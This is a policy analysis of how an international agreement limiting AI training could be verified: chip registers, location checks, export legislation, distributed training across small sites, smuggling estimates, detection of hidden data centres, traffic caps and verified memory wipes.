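| Register of serial numbers | Who is responsible for it and where it should be | Under a year | Errors in the opening inventory |
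| Inspection of a random sample | That it was present and, if tested, genuine on that day | Now | Small losses escape |
| Return request | That it was in the country when the request came | About a year | Needs a register and staff to receive chips |
| Seals and cameras | That nobody has moved it since the last check | Under a year for cameras at data centres | Seals reveal a theft only at the next visit |
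| Supervised sites | The same, at fewer places | Days or weeks to locate large sites; longer to move chips | Small collections are hard to find |
| Location check | Nothing until it has power | One to four years | Stolen keys |
| Expiring licence | That it can do little without permission | Several years | Needs new or modified hardware |

Estimates of when location checks could be ready vary widely because researchers make different assumptions about who might cheat. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be ready in about a year, assuming the cheaters are smugglers. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years because they assume that a government with physical access to the chips will spend billions of dollars to defeat the check.

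Expiring licences take longer because the chips must resist that kind of attack. The MIRI authors' notes rely on a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, who estimated it would take two to five years to develop ideal security against states that would cheat but fear being caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Aarne and colleagues thought producing enough new secure chips might then take four more years, while the MIRI authors think retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years instead. Adding the stages gives six to nine years for new chips and three to seven for retrofits.

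Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one type of retrofit, a tamper-proof box that holds the existing chip and a small secure processor. They estimate that the box would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The processor doesn't have to be fast, so designers can concentrate on making it secure.

Both retrofit estimates depend on inspectors already knowing where the chips are, so the opening inventory comes first here too. An agreement that slowed chip production would make retrofitting more important. When the world's stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025, new designs soon make up most of it. If production nearly stopped, existing chips would remain most of the stock until they wore out.

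### Pilots and laws in 2026

The year's practical tests all concern exports. In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that buys American chips, announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and described it as a voluntary pilot, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI security*. G42's announcement was a statement of intent by a company with a strong interest in pleasing Washington, so it is better evidence of what buyers will accept than of whether the tracking works.

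On November 30, Nvidia went further and said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that reports which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is probably around 1 percent of the world's AI computing power or less. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

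Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would begin, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. The tool runs as a program on the customer's servers and only reads data, so it can't disable anything. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. It also can't report on chips in storage, because they aren't installed in a running server.

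In Congress, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips they export. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. An arms-control inspector would learn the most about stored chips from site inspections and the least from sworn statements.

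The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence legislation every year for half a century.

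Even if it passes, the Act will not create the kind of register an agreement needs. It covers exports, so it leaves out the chips in American data centres, which a Chinese negotiator would most want to count. It also can't be read as requiring a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that hinders a chip, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would have to verify a licence before going online. That would come much closer to solving the problem of stored chips, but only for chips built with the licence check.

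### Spying, stolen keys and rigged devices

Governments will worry that inspectors are spies. A visitor to a running data centre might learn how a rival builds its clusters, or get close enough to steal a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends strict limits on what inspectors and their devices can see. The worry is weaker for storage, since a boxed chip holds no model and a warehouse contains few secrets. Return requests would keep inspectors out altogether. The register may be more sensitive, because it lists where a country keeps a strategic resource and an enemy could use it to choose targets, though it would reveal little about large data centres that intelligence agencies don't already know.

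A party that extracts the secret key from a chip can put the key in a cheap device at the declared location and move the real chip elsewhere. The device will then pass every location check. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable state with physical access to them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Until someone shows that it works on many thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it, location checks will need occasional visits as a backup.

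Both sides also have to trust the inspecting devices. The inspected party may suspect that a camera or a secure processor contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect that the other side has altered it. Baker and colleagues propose hardware that both sides vet together. In a plan that Ansari reviews, Petrie and colleagues recommend basing a secure processor on published designs so that anyone could look for flaws. But the tamper-proof enclosures that the strongest versions need do not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress.

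The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a related objection, that a built-in check can give attackers a way in. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. Officials repeatedly said it was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it. The precedent is a fair warning about remote licences, which need a channel that can disable a chip. It applies much less to seals, cameras and test servers, which require no change to the chip.

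Ansari argues that inspectors shouldn't demand devices that nobody can defeat, as long as tampering leaves evidence and the party responsible faces consequences. Nuclear inspection works in roughly this way. The standard is reasonable for a warehouse with cameras, which would reveal tampering the same day. It would be too weak for a device that inspectors examine every 90 days, because 1,000 chips can finish a prohibited run well before the next visit.

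## Small clusters, consumer hardware and hidden chips

Seals, cameras and licences help only with declared chips. Some chips are lawfully undeclared because the rules exempt small clusters and ordinary consumer hardware. A party may also conceal chips it should have declared. Drafters can narrow the exemptions by changing definitions, but inspectors have to find concealed chips.

### How small clusters add up

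Developers have learned to train a single model at many sites over ordinary internet connections. In the earlier example, a party spread 10,000 chips over 625 sites, each small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. That party might be able to start a large training run without first trucking the chips back together, which had seemed necessary.

In normal training, the chips exchange data at every step, which requires very fast links. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for a number of steps. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes and carry on. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute computing power, and argues that policy debates often confuse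 the two. The difference matters to inspectors because one organisation that buys hardware for hundreds of sites leaves purchase records, while a community project may have no large buyer.

Spreading the work out wastes computing power. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, averaging more of them helps less and less, and a small site has room only for a small model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, MIRI, 2026) simulates these losses, assuming about two years of training and sites just under the draft's speed limit. In the simulation, 625 sites do as much useful training in that time as a single cluster would with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same chips in one hall would do that much training in less than four months.

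The table gives Rahman's results for three sizes of run. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed 1 percent annual chance of discovery for each site, independent of the other sites.

| Size of run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Chance that somebody discovers at least one site in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 4 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 50 percent |
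| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | Practically certain |

The first row is unsurprising, because Scher and colleagues had already calculated that a single site of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. The draft therefore accepted from the start that slow training at small sites could reach that level. The second row is more worrying, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the draft's limit and each of the 34 sites would be no bigger than a university lab's cluster. The third is expensive for its result, which would be only about as good as a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one place, because small sites can't hold a model of the right size.

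All of this is extrapolated from smaller runs. The largest published run with this family of methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's limit. Rahman fitted several of the loss estimates to experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Training across two sites, or even 34, is therefore fairly close to what developers have already done, but nobody has tried anything near 4,706 sites. Rahman thinks the basic finding, that such runs can cross the proposed thresholds, holds despite the uncertainty about the largest runs.

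The draft already forbids this kind of training, but a violation would be hard to prove. An inspector who finds one site sees 16 chips, which anyone may own, and MIRI concedes that the owner can deny they are part of anything larger.

Renting the chips would be riskier for the evader than owning them. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies can probably detect customers who split up their work to stay below a threshold. A cloud company can compare all the jobs on its own machines, but nobody can do this across privately owned sites.

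### What the memory limit achieves

MIRI responded in April 2026 with the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit mentioned earlier. Memory determines how large a model a site can train. By Rahman's figures, 16 H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters, or roughly 14 bytes of memory per parameter. The older Nvidia A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but its larger-memory version has as much memory. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep 50 of these A100s in one place and train a model of around 240 billion parameters, but the memory limit allows only 16.

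When MIRI announced the change, it estimated that an evader would need five times as many sites and that the cost would nearly double. Rahman's full paper, published the following month, keeps the factor of five but puts the extra cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. With the paper's figures, the 34 sites in the table become about 170, and the cost rises from $31 million to about $46 million. The extra $15 million wouldn't stop a government or a large company, but the extra sites might, because they raise the chance of discovery from 50 to 97 percent, on the same assumption of 1 percent per site per year.

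However, a site with 16 H100s still exceeds neither limit, and two such sites are enough for the prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues have considered cutting the limit to eight H100s, but the same run would then probably just be split across four or five sites. A limit on cluster size can't enforce such a low threshold by itself, so the parties would also need to know who has bought the chips.

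Whistleblowers seem to offer less protection against a secret network than MIRI suggested. MIRI argued that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, so some technician would be bound to report it. In Rahman's simulator, even 10^26 FLOP requires fewer than 5,000 sites, and an organisation running 170 sites might manage with a few dozen trusted staff.

### Gaming cards and the edge of "AI chip"

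The graphics card in a gaming PC does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip, but more slowly. MIRI estimates that an H100 equals three to ten consumer PCs, so 3,000 to 10,000 PCs would have the raw speed of 1,000 H100s, which could complete 10^24 FLOP in a month.

They would do far worse in practice. At 14 bytes per parameter, a card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model of fewer than two billion parameters. To train anything larger, the owner would have to split the model across many cards, which would need to exchange data constantly over connections that are much too slow. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much this would slow training.

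Training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander concludes that nobody could assemble that many in secret. The post defends *Plan A*, a scenario for a verified agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in July 2026.

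The conclusion is sound for a frontier model, but less so for the MIRI draft's much lower limit. Alexander says the largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If that was Covenant-72B, a frontier run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the draft's limit. If the number of devices needed scales in proportion to compute, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would need 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's phones and computers. That is still roughly a million ordinary devices, which would be hard to hide, but fewer would be needed if they were fast gaming PCs. Consumer hardware is probably a minor problem today, but it could become a serious one if algorithms keep improving.

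A definition of "AI chip" has to exclude home computers. The MIRI draft's definition depends on whether a chip is a specialised circuit designed mainly for AI, which could lead to disputes about the designer's intent. Price is no better as a test. Alexander points out that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. But Rahman prices the A100 at $7,000, and 50 of those are enough for a useful training site.

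High-bandwidth memory is probably the best way to distinguish AI chips from consumer hardware. Leading AI chips use it, while gaming cards use a cheaper kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Inspectors could therefore count it at the source. A definition based on this memory would cover old A100s and exclude gaming cards. It would need a second test, for speed, to cover fast data-centre chips that use cheaper memory.

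Rahman says that the new limit in MIRI's amendment would not cover farms of graphics cards used for film rendering, because the cards lack high-bandwidth memory. MIRI's announcement describes the limit in the same way, but the amended definition refers only to "accelerator memory". Read literally, that could include the memory on a graphics card, in which case 54 cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. Adding "high-bandwidth" to the definition would remove the ambiguity.

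Any exemption also needs a review date. *Plan A* treats consumer production as a future risk. If production were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments could cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, so their fairly hopeful findings on enforcement, discussed below, don't apply to it.

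### What smuggling reveals about concealed chips

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how many chips can go untracked. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing power.

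Epoch AI estimated how much computing power has been smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. One estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing hardware. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total: the alleged Super Micro scheme and an apparent shortfall at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

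The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the brokers. The median was 700,000.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Estimates of total smuggling differ by a factor of eight across that range. The market estimate is a useful check because sellers have to make themselves known to customers, so journalists posing as customers can find them.

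Similar totals from other researchers are weaker support than they appear, because the estimates share a source. Epoch AI and the analyst Aqib Zakaria, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, both modelled the Chinese market largely on earlier work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging its two estimates narrows the final range. The separate estimates ran from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the final range.

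The estimate shows inspectors how much hardware the exporting side can lose track of within a few years, even with strict rules and a strong interest in enforcing them. It doesn't measure what China would hide under an agreement, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China and Beijing could declare them all on the first day.

The Megaspeed case also shows that comparing purchases with inventory can reveal missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it listed the hardware at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison couldn't show where the other 50,000 or so had gone. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reported that American officials have secretly tracked some shipments to learn where chips go. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed making foreign owners prove periodically that their chips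 are not in China. That would identify the missing chips and the exporters responsible for them, so nobody would have to estimate the total from court cases.

### Plan A's estimate of the hidden share

Smuggling is mostly the work of traders seeking profit, but a government that meant to cheat on an agreement could plan ahead. *Plan A* estimates how much compute China could acquire if it began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and the United States made competent efforts to prevent it. The 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, all acquired without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate covers what China could have at the start, before inspectors begin searching for it.

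Other percentages quoted from the same plan measure different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, traces that figure to Alexander's post and contrasts it with the scenario, in which each side becomes confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Investigators in the scenario fail to trace about 1 percent of chip sales to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and some chips have gone out of use. They later find half of the missing chips in data centres visible on satellite images. To find the last 0.5 percent, governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

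Outside researchers are still far from reducing the share of untraced AI chips to the 1 percent in *Plan A*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 22 percent untraced. About a quarter of those are in China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to company accounts would surely do better than researchers working from public documents, so 1 percent is possible. But no government has tried, and *Plan A* says its authors had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

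*Plan A* presents hidden chips as a smaller risk than one might expect. Its scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, when the world has about 200 million and devotes roughly half of them to AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power of open research. *Plan A*'s best guess is that progress towards superintelligence is six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

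A factor of 200 is 2.3 factors of ten. If the same rule held at every scale, the covert project would be 6^2.3, or about 60, times slower than open research running at full speed, with a range from about 18 to 120. This extrapolates a rule of thumb a long way, but the result fits Alexander's report that the authors think a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

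The calculation assumes that the covert project can't borrow much from everyone else. A better algorithm that leaks helps a hidden project as much as an open one, so *Plan A* would restrict new algorithms and have the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, which do not leak. One reader asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the restricted algorithms by itself. It seems that only a shortage of chips for experiments would. A team that stole a finished model would also start much further ahead, and *Plan A* lists how to prevent such theft among the questions that still need research.

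The comparison with 200 million chips also depends on open research continuing. Under the MIRI draft, open research would mostly stop, so a covert project would have no fast-moving rivals. It would only have to train a dangerous model before being discovered, and 500,000 chips can complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 58 days. The same hidden chips are therefore a greater threat to an agreement that halts AI development than to one that slows it.

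### A small share of a large stock

The world's stock of chips has become so large that even 1% of it is significant. The table applies three of *Plan A*'s percentages to the stock at the end of 2025 and to the stock projected for 2029. The training times assume that all the hidden chips work together in one place, which favors the evader.

| Hidden share | Chips hidden out of 20 million | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Chips hidden out of 200 million | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
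|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 20,000 | 4 years | 200,000 | 145 days |
| 0.5 percent | 100,000 | 289 days | 1 million | 29 days |
| 1.4 percent | 280,000 | 103 days | 2.8 million | 10 days |

Even the smallest number of chips in the table, 20,000, would finish a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

The unmonitored share of the world's AI chips can also fall without making anyone safer. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If they all still work in 2029, they will be 0.3 percent of a stock of 200 million. An inspectorate could then report that it had cut the unmonitored share by 90 percent, even if it had found none of them. An agreement should therefore express the tolerable amount of undeclared compute as a number of chips, and lower that number as algorithms improve.

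### Finding hidden sites

A government that hid a million chips would need somewhere to run them, and large sites are easy to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site must be before the usual detection methods stop working, assuming at first that nobody tries to disguise the building.

| Size of site | Power needed | Appearance from outside | What an inspector could confuse it with |
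|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 known data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings |

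Satellites can spot the largest of these clusters by their cooling towers. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A cluster of 1,000 chips has no such towers, so it lacks most of the features a satellite could recognise.

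An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their dividing line of 10,000 chips is based on this one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But if a party disguises its buildings, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to conceal.

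Whether it is enough for satellites to detect sites of 10,000 chips depends on the training limit. A site of that size needs about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level that two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would prohibit, so satellites alone would offer decent protection at that limit. It needs 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives inspectors some time to search. But it can finish the 10^24 FLOP run that the MIRI draft prohibits in about three days, and a site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, can do so in a month. An agreement with such a low limit can't rely on searching for buildings.

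Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators also need help from the local electricity company, which a government hiding its own data centre is unlikely to allow. Power records are more useful against a private company whose government wants to catch it.

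Supply records cover chips in buildings of any size, so they are probably the most valuable source of information about small sites. A party that spreads chips over many places has to buy more of them, because distributed training is inefficient. Rahman calculates that reaching 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from small sites would take about $441 million of hardware, and auditors should notice private spending on that scale. However, tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal its location.

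Investigators can also infer how many chips a country has from how many it needs to train and serve its models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes this method and another that adds up every chip the country might have obtained. If the inferred number were well above the declared number, inspectors would have grounds to ask questions. Inferring the number from models would miss a secret project that released nothing.

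People are the remaining source of information, and they become more useful as the operation grows. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a covert project with 500,000 chips would have about ten failures an hour. It would need technicians to deal with them, and each additional technician might reveal the project.

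Rewards could encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, had passed the Senate when Rahman's paper appeared in May 2026. Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against states, because an engineer in a secret government laboratory can't easily reach a foreign hotline and risks far more than losing a job.

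In Rahman's assessment, short-notice inspections and a chip register with location checks work somewhat better against states. Rahman ranks monitoring internet traffic for signs of distributed training last, because almost all traffic is encrypted and the volumes involved are not unusual. Inspectors who find one small site of a suspected network should visit the others at the same time if possible, since some training methods continue when a few sites drop out.

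The search should get easier if the parties control new production. Once every new chip is registered as it leaves the factory, a party can't add to its hidden stock or replace chips that break, so inspectors are looking for a fixed number of ageing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see detection mainly as a task for the beginning of an agreement. But better algorithms make hidden chips more useful over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a hidden site of 1,000 chips can do after two years what took 9,000 at the start, without becoming any easier to distinguish from a supermarket in overhead images.

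## Inference hardware turned back to training

An agreement that stops training but permits inference leaves most of the world's AI chips installed and running in declared buildings, so a party that wants to break out may not need hidden chips. Switching the declared chips to training is the fastest of the four routes back, and inspectors would not detect it by counting chips, because none would be missing.

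Several groups have therefore proposed ways to check that declared chips run only inference. So far these are designs and small prototypes that nobody has tried in a working AI data centre.

### What training needs that inference does not

Data centres mount AI chips in cabinets called racks. In Nvidia's GB200 design, each rack holds up to 72 chips. Large sites connect the racks with two networks. The backend network carries the heavy traffic between racks during training, and the frontend network carries prompts, answers and occasionally a model file.

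In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, which takes about ten seconds for a large model, the groups have to combine the changes each has calculated. Each group's changes are about as large as the model itself. In inference, a rack can serve its users without exchanging data with other racks.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data groups of chips would exchange in training and in inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group would have to exchange about 1.3 terabytes per step, or roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips running inference needs about 10^6 bytes per second, a hundred thousand times less.

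Training also takes more memory than inference. A rack that runs a trillion-parameter model needs 1 terabyte for the parameters if it stores each one in 8 bits. To train the model, it must also store the data used to adjust each parameter, which brings the total to 8 to 16 terabytes, based on figures in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The contents of that memory, including the parameters, change at every training step.

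### Limits on the data leaving each rack

*Plan A* would physically remove the backend network. That may not be enough by itself, because the frontend network in a modern data centre is also fast, so the parties would need to cap the data that each rack can send and receive. Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second, and a rack must send one 1-terabyte update for a trillion-parameter model:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

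Under the cap, a training step that used to take ten seconds takes more than a day, so ordinary training runs 10,000 times slower, while inference barely slows down.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four Nvidia A100s in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. They then tried DiLoCo, a distributed training method, with 500 steps between exchanges. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

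The alarm caught a careless cheat, but a more patient one would spread each exchange out to stay below 1 megabyte per second. The prototype has a second alarm that goes off above 2 gigabytes in an hour, and sending the same 100 gigabytes under that limit would take at least 50 hours. This would slow the training run but not stop it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that their monitor is trivial to fake because it is software running on the operator's own machines. A real agreement would need a separate device on each line.

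Distributed training is the main threat to this check. The Covenant-72B run compressed its exchanges by a factor of 146, as Rahman notes, and made one every 30 steps. The table applies those settings to a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps. Before compression, the changes to that model would take 4 terabytes in the 32-bit format used to calculate the factor of 146.

| Training method | Data per exchange | Computing between exchanges | Time to send at 10 MB per second | Slowdown |
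|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in 8-bit format | 1 terabyte | 10 seconds | 28 hours | About 10,000 times |
| Covenant-72B's settings | 27 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| The same, with an exchange every 300 steps | 27 gigabytes | 50 minutes | 46 minutes | About 2 times, or almost none if sending and computing overlap |

The tenfold figure is rough. Covenant-72B used about 20 copies of a much smaller model, whereas a frontier data centre would need thousands. Nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way to measure how the compression affected performance. The calculation also covers only the data a rack sends. Each rack must also receive the combined changes of all the others, which probably compress less well.

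The last row suggests that the true slowdown could also be smaller. By Rahman's formula, exchanging every 300 steps instead of every 30 increases the efficiency lost in training a 250-billion-parameter model from about 7 percent to 12 percent. The formula is based on small experiments, and Rahman finds that averaging many copies usually reduces efficiency far more than waiting between exchanges does. So 10,000 greatly overestimates the protection, and nobody knows whether the right number is closer to 2 or 100.

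### Models that do and don't fit in a rack

The cap works much better against a model too large for one rack, because the parts of the model then have to exchange data between racks during every step. Lucid Computing, a company that plans to build such a system, proposes to size racks for the largest permitted model. Its example rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory and serves a model of 6 trillion parameters. A cheat training one copy of a model ten times larger would need at least 480 terabytes, or 36 racks.

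The company would add a router that sends each request to a random rack, so a rack holding one part of the model could rarely reach the rack holding the next. Lucid Computing estimates that these measures together would slow the larger run by a factor of at least 350, even with a looser cap of 125 megabytes per second.

The estimate comes from an appendix that an AI model generated, and nobody has tested the design. If the operator could put all the racks holding the same part of the model behind one router, random routing would do no harm and the penalty could fall to about 25. The company therefore wants an auditor to shuffle the racks among routers from time to time.

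The design doesn't cover models that fit in one rack, which is a serious gap if the training limit is low. A model suited to a run of 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and needs roughly 1.3 terabytes of memory to train, a tenth of what the rack holds. One rack would complete that run in 40 days at the speed Lucid Computing assumes, but that speed looks generous, so 80 days may be more realistic. The same rack would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in four to eight days. It would send no data to other racks, so a cap on traffic between racks couldn't prevent this.

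### Verified memory wipes

Training also requires keeping a continually updated model in memory, which a verified wipe erases. The operator overwrites everything stored on a rack, proves that it has done so, and reloads only approved files. Any training progress since the last wipe is lost unless the rack has already sent it elsewhere.

Inspectors need proof that the memory is empty. *Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method the firm has been testing. The inspector sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate a long series of values that fill its whole memory. Most of these values depend on earlier ones, so the machine can't produce one without calculating many others. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In Amodo's example, a processor can do 40,900 calculations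 in that time but would need at least 65,536 to recreate a missing value. It can answer in time only if the value is already in memory, and a memory filled with these values has no room for other data.

Every device must go through this at the same time, or the operator could move the hidden data from one to another.

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200s. From those speeds it estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, one server in the rack, would take 43 minutes. Trays can be wiped in parallel, so a rack wiped once a day would lose about 3 percent of its time.

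Permanent storage is much slower to wipe. Amodo took an hour and 35 minutes to fill a 1-terabyte drive, averaging about 160 megabytes per second on a drive its maker rates at 4,000. The often-quoted figure of about 24 hours for a GB200 system extrapolates from that one drive to the system's 15 terabytes of storage, and nobody has tested it on a full rack. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time considerably.

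It is less clear how much data would survive the wipe. Drives keep spare capacity that the computer normally can't address, and an operator who rewrote the drives' internal software might hide data there. One reading of Amodo's table of memory in a GB200 system puts this spare capacity at more than 100 terabytes across a rack, enough to hold the full training data of a trillion-parameter model several times over. Amodo expects the wipe to miss less than 1 gigabyte once it has built a minimal operating system for it. The two figures probably measure different things, since the smaller one seems to cover the software that must stay in memory during the wipe.

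Moving the drives out of the racks would solve most of this. Racks without permanent storage would need only the 43-minute wipe and would reload approved models from a supervised store. Amodo says it still has to study this arrangement.

Daily wipes only work with a tight cap on traffic. In the example of a single rack training a 91-billion-parameter model, the parameters take up 91 gigabytes in 8-bit format. At 10 megabytes per second, the rack can send them out in two and a half hours before the wipe and load them back in another two and a half hours afterward. The cheater loses five hours of each day, plus some efficiency because the other working data is lost. At 1 megabyte per second, sending the parameters takes 25 hours, too long to finish between wipes. Compressing them would shorten the transfer, so even this cap leaves little margin.

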